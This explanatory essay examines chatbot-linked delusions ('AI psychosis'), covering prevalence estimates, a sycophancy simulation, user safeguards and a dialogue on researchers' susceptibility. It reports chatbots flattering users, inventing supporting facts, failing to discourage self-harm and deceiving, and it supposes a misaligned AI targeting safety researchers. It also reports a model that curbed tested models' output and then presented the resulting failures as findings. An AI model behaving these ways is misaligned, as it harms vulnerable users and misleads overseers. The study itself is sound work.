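In the original excerpts, 86.2% of the chatbot replies tested for delusional behaviour showed it, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. This comparison overstates the progress, because the researchers had chosen excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly, and almost any second attempt would look better. GPT-4o itself scored 50.3% when it went through the same conversations again, and that score is a fairer baseline. The drop from 50.3% to 15.6% is still large. Other companies' models did not all improve as much, and one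 version of Grok 4.20 was still at 70%.

Longer conversations made model behaviour worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A short test can therefore make a model look safer than it would be for a heavy user. The replays also left out memory features, which may make behaviour worse in real chats. But with a newer model, the conversation might never have gone that far.

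### How common is it?

Scott Alexander (2025), in *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, made an early attempt to estimate how often this happens. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, surveyed 4,156 of his readers without telling them the topic beforehand. He asked whether they themselves, their family, their co-workers or their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis, and they reported 77 cases. If each reader was answering for about 150 people, the rate is:

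77 ÷ (4,156 × 150) ≈ 1 in 8,000

Chatbots had been popular for only about a year, so Alexander treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000. To check the method, he asked the same readers how many people close to them had an identical twin or were called Michael. The answers came close to the known rates. This suggests that readers can count their friends reliably, but they are much more likely to know a friend's name than a friend's private delusion. Alexander accepts that his figure covers only cases serious enough for friends to notice.

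He could classify 60 of the cases from readers' descriptions. In 19, the person already had a psychotic illness, and in another 19 they had a major risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories. The other 22 people had no known risk factors. Of these, 16 had only developed somewhat crankish beliefs, and six seemed to have become fully psychotic. Counting only this last group gives his strict estimate of about 1 in 100,000 a year.

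Alexander stands by his broad figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate. He found it uncommon for someone with no known risk factors to become fully psychotic, but he believes chatbots can make people worse. He thinks most people avoid strange beliefs mainly because others would laugh at them, and someone who talks mostly to a chatbot loses that protection. In a process known as delusional spiraling, the user suggests an odd idea, the chatbot repeats it in a slightly stronger form, and both become more confident with each round. In someone prone to mania, the excitement can also cause lost sleep, which can trigger a full episode.

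Clinical reports tend to support this view of who is affected. *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they're probably making it worse* reports that Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist who described 12 inpatients with recent, obsessive chatbot use, said AI was speeding up and intensifying psychosis in vulnerable people but not causing it. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice during a drug-induced episode.

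The largest clinical study so far came out in October 2026. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for notes that mentioned AI. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read their notes by hand. Chatbot use had apparently made psychosis worse in 28 patients, or 0.013% of the 215,712.

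The researchers judged that the chatbot had brought on symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three of the 28 cases, and had amplified existing symptoms in 18. Three in 28 is close to Alexander's six in 60, although both numbers are small and the categories differ a little. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients whose notes mentioned only harmless uses of AI. That difference could suggest that chatbots trigger new illness, but 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before.

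Bergson and colleagues say their figure converges with OpenAI's report that 0.07% of weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because the estimates count different things:

| Source | What it counts | Among whom | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, broad | Cases that friends noticed in about a year | Readers and people close to them | 1 in 10,000 |
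| Alexander, strict | The same, but fully psychotic with no known risk factors | Readers and people close to them | 1 in 100,000 |
| Bergson and colleagues | Patients whose notes link chatbot use to worse psychosis, over about three years | Mental health patients at one centre | 1.3 in 10,000 |
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause | ChatGPT users active in a given week | 7 in 10,000 |

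The hospital figure is probably too low, since chatbot use appears in the notes only if somebody mentions it. OpenAI's figure includes people who would have been ill anyway. Even Alexander's broad rate would mean 50,000 cases a year among 500 million people, about as many as used ChatGPT each week in early 2025. All of this work is weak on causation. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, concludes that the evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

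### Psychosis, or something quieter?

The writer deepfates objected that the label "LLM psychosis" lumps together different things, including breakdowns that would have happened anyway and experiences that are merely new and strange. Some psychiatrists have similar doubts. James MacCabe of King's College London told TIME that "psychosis" may be a misnomer, because these cases consist mainly of delusions, while psychosis usually also involves symptoms such as hallucinations and disordered thinking. John Torous, who directs a digital psychiatry division in Boston, said in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that the popular worry looks very different from what emergency departments and clinics are seeing.

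Even "delusion" may be too strong for many of them. A psychiatry resident on LessWrong pointed out that psychiatrists call something between an ordinary belief and a delusion an "over-valued idea". Someone with an over-valued idea holds it far more firmly than the evidence warrants but will at least admit that a critic has a point, which a deluded person won't do. For example, if a man has the delusion that the government put a tracker in his tooth, pulling out the tooth and smashing it open won't change his mind.

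Psychiatrists also consider how many other people share a belief. Alexander observes that when social media leads a thousand people to the same bizarre conspiracy theory, nobody calls them psychotic, but if chatbots lead a thousand people to a thousand different ones, each of them might qualify as psychotic. He isn't sure whether that is a real difference or just a convention for counting cases.

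DaystarEld accepted much of this criticism in a 2026 essay but argued that the people in these cases have all become so bad at updating on evidence against their beliefs that they lose contact with the reality other people share. DaystarEld suggests calling this *folie à machine*, after *folie à deux*, an old psychiatric term for a delusion that one person passes to another. Most of those affected still work and hold normal conversations. Deepfates had proposed tracking emergency visits related to schizophrenia, but that count would leave out people who email professors about their new physics, because they don't go to the emergency room.

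One of them was a childhood friend of the therapist's, who ran his own business and also inspected bridges for his city. Over "nearly 5000 pages" of conversation, he had used a chatbot persona called Lux to try to unify Newton, Einstein and quantum physics. He thought he was being careful, because he had asked Lux to check for errors hundreds of times and it always admitted the mistakes he pointed out. But a chatbot can admit every error its user finds and still miss the ones he can't see. The therapist tried to show him the problems with his method and only partly succeeded.

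The argument about hospital figures seems right, which makes low clinical numbers less reassuring and the quieter harm difficult to measure. Alexander's survey offers a little support, since 16 of his 60 cases were people who had picked up odd ideas from a chatbot but otherwise stayed mostly normal. He also has a relative who had an alternative theory of evolution long before chatbots existed and has now returned to it with their help. Someone who met this relative today might easily blame the chatbot for the theory.

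DaystarEld concedes that the recent flood of crank letters to well-known scientists may only mean that existing cranks have found a new tool, and calls for studies that follow heavy and light users over time and account for the traits they started with. The psychiatry resident, who had been sceptical, took the problem more seriously after reading the essay, because it describes people he would not expect to meet in a clinic. He still didn't think it was a big deal, at least for now.

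## Which safeguards have been proposed, and do they work?

The most obvious simple precaution is to talk to chatbots less, which people might accept even if they disagree about how often chatbots do serious harm. In July 2025 a post on LessWrong asked readers to minimise their direct use of chatbots because their sanity might be at stake. Its author expected AI to become superhumanly persuasive within the decade, and possibly within two years. A misaligned AI, one with aims its developers didn't intend, might then try to drive safety researchers into psychosis, or just distract them, because they would try to shut it down.

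One writer's rule of thumb was that the longer people argue with someone, the more influence they give that person. The writer's grandparents once accepted a "free vacation" that required them to spend a few hours alone with a timeshare salesman. They bought a timeshare, even though they were bright and had publicly committed to not buying one.

### Does less exposure help?

Several readers objected. One found chatbots too useful to give up and saw the known cases as accidents, since driving customers mad hurts a company's business. Another thought the threat would exist only briefly, if at all, because the AI would have to be capable enough to attack a researcher's mind through a chat window, but not capable enough to do its damage elsewhere, and would have to see safety researchers as worth attacking. A third asked how a chatbot that forgets each conversation could influence someone over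 weeks. That objection is weaker for products with memory features.

Another reader thought the fear was misdirected and compared chatbots to Ouija boards, which reflect what the players put in. Some players make themselves miserable and blame a demon. Whether or not demons exist, it makes sense to put the board away if the messages become frightening and hard to treat as pretend.

The comparison weakens the post's explanation but not its advice, because time in the chat matters under either explanation. In replays by Moore and colleagues, longer conversations made newer models behave worse, but the replays can't show whether people who spent less time chatting would keep sounder beliefs.

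For people who won't quit using AI, one commenter suggested limiting the length of interactions, using text rather than audio or video, and having a weaker model rewrite a powerful model's replies. The rewriting might remove clever rhetoric, but it wouldn't change the selection of facts. The commenter also preferred tools that produce code or formal proofs, which people can test, over tools that produce prose.

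A LessWrong moderator gave firmer advice to people already in trouble, telling them to get some distance from chatbots. Another user had recommended customising a chatbot to be sceptical and critical. The moderator called this "sorta reasonable" but the wrong next step for someone who has been exploring grand patterns with an AI, because a chatbot will keep discussing almost any idea. About 20 people a day were bringing such work to the moderators, and most of it didn't make much sense. Moderators see only the failures, since people whose sceptical prompts worked don't submit bad manuscripts, but the advice was meant for people like those who do.

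### Is it enough to know about sycophancy?

Two other remedies would let people keep using chatbots as much as they like. Developers could build chatbots that state only facts, and users could learn that chatbots flatter them. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested both in a simulation. Their user wants to know whether a claim is true, for instance that vaccines are safe. The claim is true, but she starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

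1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random according to her current beliefs. If she is 70% sure of one side, she voices that side 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each one supports the truth with probability 3/5 and the falsehood with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability *π* it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
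4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Each reported fact multiplies her odds by (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5 in one direction or the other. The researchers count a "catastrophic" spiral if she becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. That takes odds of 99 to 1, and since 1.5¹¹ ≈ 86 and 1.5¹² ≈ 130, reported facts supporting the falsehood must outnumber those against it by 12. The chance of this is at most (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%, with an impartial chatbot, but 50% with one that is always sycophantic, because its replies amplify whichever side she happens to lean towards early on. In simulations of 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy, spirals were already significantly more common at *π* = 0.1. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Fanous and colleagues that put *π* between 50% and 70% for leading models.

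Suppose the chatbot can't invent facts. When the user voices the false belief, an impartial chatbot gives her a fact that supports it 40% of the time. A sycophantic one can choose between two facts, and the chance that at least one supports the belief is 1 − (3/5)² = 64%. So while she keeps voicing the false belief, the true facts she hears push her further into it. At these settings, a chatbot that is always sycophantic but never lies would cause a catastrophic spiral in roughly 15% of conversations. That is much lower than the 50% rate when it can invent facts, but still about twenty times the rate for an impartial chatbot.

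The second remedy gives the user full knowledge of how the chatbot works, except that she has to estimate *π* from its replies. If the replies agree with her suspiciously often, she learns to discount them. Spirals become much rarer at every level of sycophancy, but they are still more common than with an impartial chatbot when *π* is between 0.1 and 0.5. They decline from 0.6 upwards because heavy flattery is easy to detect. With both remedies combined, sycophancy still raised the rate of spirals significantly from *π* = 0.2. The truthful chatbot did more damage to an informed user than the one that could lie, probably because selected truths are harder to recognise as flattery. Making a chatbot less sycophantic could therefore make its remaining flattery harder for a wary user to detect.

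Still, this remedy works better for an ideal reasoner than the paper's title suggests. If the claim is true, the informed user's odds that it is false start at 1 and stay at 1 when averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Those odds can therefore reach 99, which is 99% confidence, in at most one conversation in 99. The remaining risk is about 1%, the error rate anyone should expect on beliefs they hold with 99% confidence.

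Real people do worse than that. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a mathematical discovery. Both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiraling into delusion. In other studies, some users who noticed sycophancy became more sceptical, but others didn't mind it, including one who said the chatbot was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Voicing the suspicion may not help either. When a LessWrong user told ChatGPT that it seemed to have an agenda, it replied that the user's "curiosity and skepticism are sharp".

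The researchers treat their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist. But she learns only from the chatbot and tells it her opinion in every round, two handicaps that a real user can avoid.

### Hiding whose idea it is

A user can keep her opinion out of the conversation by starting a new one. A LessWrong writer demonstrated this using the theory that the US government was behind the 9/11 attacks. GPT-4o rejected the theory when asked directly, but after some leading questions it called it "unproven, but not impossible". The writer then pasted part of that conversation into a new chat and asked for a critical evaluation, without saying where the text came from. ChatGPT warned that the text could nudge readers towards conspiracy theories.

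The fullest version of this check is in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025), a LessWrong post for people who think they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help. The advice is to give a summary of the work to a leading model they haven't discussed it with, preferably on a new account and at least with memory and personalisation off. In the suggested prompt, the user doesn't reveal that the work is their own, asks whether it is valid and new, mentions that chatbots have fooled some people into thinking they were doing research, and asks the model to keep several hypotheses open and give each a probability.

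The post also advises users to decide how much weight to give the answer before seeing it. One commenter preferred engaging with whatever arguments the model makes. The reply was that people in this situation have usually had plenty of feedback on details, and that they can easily dismiss an unwelcome verdict without some prior commitment. The post also warns against showing a critical verdict to the original chatbot, which will probably explain it away. The new chatbot can become unreliable too if the conversation continues long enough for it to pick up what the user hopes to hear. In later comments, eggsyntax planned to stop recommending Gemini because it slipped into flattery even with this prompt.

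Hiding the author doesn't help with mistakes of judgement unrelated to flattery. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none met the standard it expects of its employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that, in an earlier round of tests, models did worse on open-ended tasks, such as those that call for judgement, than on clearly defined ones such as coding. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the tested models' output so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

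### Why "be brutally honest" fails

Many users try to fix sycophancy by asking for harsh criticism. Mills argues in *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* that this is unlikely to help, because the model may then criticise everything. Suppose a chatbot told to be brutal condemns 95% of bad ideas and 90% of good ones. Its condemnation then multiplies the odds that an idea is bad by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Another LessWrong user tried telling a chatbot that his writing was by an author he disliked. The chatbot's objections were so far-fetched that he took them as a sign the writing was good, which shows that a useless review can leave someone's opinion of their own work intact.

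A user can test whether a chatbot's verdict on an idea depends on the idea's quality. One commenter compared a chatbot to an untrusted collaborator on whom one can run any number of experiments. The user could give it a strong argument and a subtly flawed one from a field they know well, in the same format and with the same prompt. If both get the same review, the chatbot's review of the user's own theory is not evidence that the theory is good.

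### Tests outside the chat

The next step in eggsyntax's advice is to turn the idea into a specific, quantitative hypothesis, publicly register what it predicts, and then run an experiment designed to prove it wrong. The prediction should be risky, meaning that it would probably fail if the idea were false. For a rough comparison, take a theory with a 1% chance of being right:

| Evidence | Chance if the theory is right | Chance if it is wrong | New probability |
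|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot praises it | 90% | 80% | 1.1% |
| A risky prediction comes true | 90% | 5% | 15% |

The figures are invented, but they show why even a successful prediction leaves most such theories probably wrong, and why praise hardly matters.

A commenter on the post objected that plenty of good science doesn't work this way, such as making observations, building equipment and finding simpler explanations for known results. Eggsyntax mostly agreed, but kept the strict version because readers who had been fooled would otherwise assume that their own ideas were exempt. That worry seems fair, since one reader recognised their own project in the post's list of warning signs, felt "crushed and humiliated", half-decided that the post didn't apply to theory-building, and kept going.

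Some of the advice from 2025 also relied on what chatbots couldn't do. Mills warned that they stop being reliable just where a user tries to do something original. AI has since proved major open problems in mathematics. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A chatbot's involvement is therefore no longer a good reason to dismiss a result. (Eggsyntax had already said as much in 2025.)

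But a model's praise is no better as evidence than before. A formalised proof is much better evidence, because the software that checks it gives the same answer whatever the user hopes. The 2025 advice exempted pure mathematics from the experimental test without offering an alternative, and formal checking provides one. The software confirms only the theorem as written, so someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what the user thinks it means. A theory of consciousness or a new moral framework usually can't be formalised in this way.

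The remaining check for those ideas is other people. Mills advises writers to go "cold turkey" by writing the idea down without AI help and trying a version of a few sentences on other humans. But getting an answer can be hard. The reader who felt crushed never heard back from the experts they contacted, and eventually prepared a paper for peer review because reviewers would at least have to read it.

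Human feedback isn't always good either. When a LessWrong user posted a warning about depending on AI, a commenter replied that most people's feedback has little to do with an idea's quality, and that eventually people have to try things out. The user conceded immediately, then admitted asking an AI how to reply without looking foolish. The commenter is right that a friend's opinion can be as uninformative as a chatbot's. An expert who can point to a faulty equation is more useful, because the person seeking feedback can check it.

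These checks mostly address sycophancy. To guard against persuasion, a user can also ask whose interests a new belief would serve. This question is most useful when someone stands to gain, such as when a shopping assistant recommends its owner's products or a chatbot argues that its user should confide in it instead of in friends. The answer can't show that the belief is false, because true beliefs serve people's interests too. The question also works badly against flattery, because the user is usually the one who likes the conclusion most.

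### Are alignment researchers susceptible too?

Researchers who study AI models can't easily avoid them, and some think their experience protects them from being persuaded. The question came up in *Dialogue*, a public conversation in 2026 between Gabriel Alfour, who runs projects aimed at slowing AI development, and the alignment researcher known as davidad. They discussed whether goodness is a "natural abstraction", roughly a concept that very different minds would all arrive at because it fits the structure of the world. Davidad thought recent language models had grasped this concept, which would make alignment much easier. He said his confidence in the idea had returned over the past year "as a result of talking to LLMs about it".

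He knew how that sounded, and said his earlier self would have been very suspicious. Alfour said that he and others had expected it to happen. In his view, people's brains adapt to whatever they spend time with, however clever they are. They pick up its associations and tastes, and start to imagine its reactions when they think, so a person who mainly talks to something that isn't tied to reality will adapt to that.

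Davidad agreed about the adaptation and said he had deliberately increased it to learn more from the models. If he were protecting only his own judgement, he would have stayed away from them. But he considered himself unusually well suited to understanding them and thought the work was worth the risk. He also wanted some people to avoid language models entirely, so that not everyone's thinking would be compromised if his was.

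In the comments on *Dialogue*, a reader asked whether holding one's beliefs lightly was enough. Alfour answered that detachment doesn't stop the process, and that people who take no precautions are captured by their surroundings by default. The reader had been thinking "I would know if I'm cognitively impaired", but conceded that an impaired person would think so too.

Davidad suggested a more active defence. He thought some models had been capable of these effects since 2024, even on LessWrong readers, and he had twice taken a week's break from them, talking to people before deciding whether to go further. He recommended insisting on honesty and learning to detect and push back on increasingly subtle deceptions. Alfour called this advice harmful, arguing that someone who keeps objecting until they see no more deception has probably reached the limit of what they can notice. He would be more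 impressed if a model stopped lying after a couple of objections and no subtler lies followed.

Davidad replied that he had never claimed the deceptions stop. He still noticed some every day, and blamed them on flaws in reinforcement learning that hide a more truthful tendency. This answers the charge that he had mistaken silence for honesty, but he can't infer from the deceptions he catches how many he misses. Alfour's argument about pushback is stronger. A more informative check would be to give the transcripts to a colleague who hasn't spent a thousand hours with the models, and compare the colleague's findings with his.

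Alfour's broader claim is harder to test. He gives no measurements for it, and real improvement in the models would explain davidad's change of mind at least as well. Davidad predicts that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will have largely dissolved by 2032, though this won't yet be common knowledge everywhere. Alfour's list of what would convince him includes accepted solutions to enduring disputes such as abortion and euthanasia, provided that they don't spread through "mass LLM psychosis".
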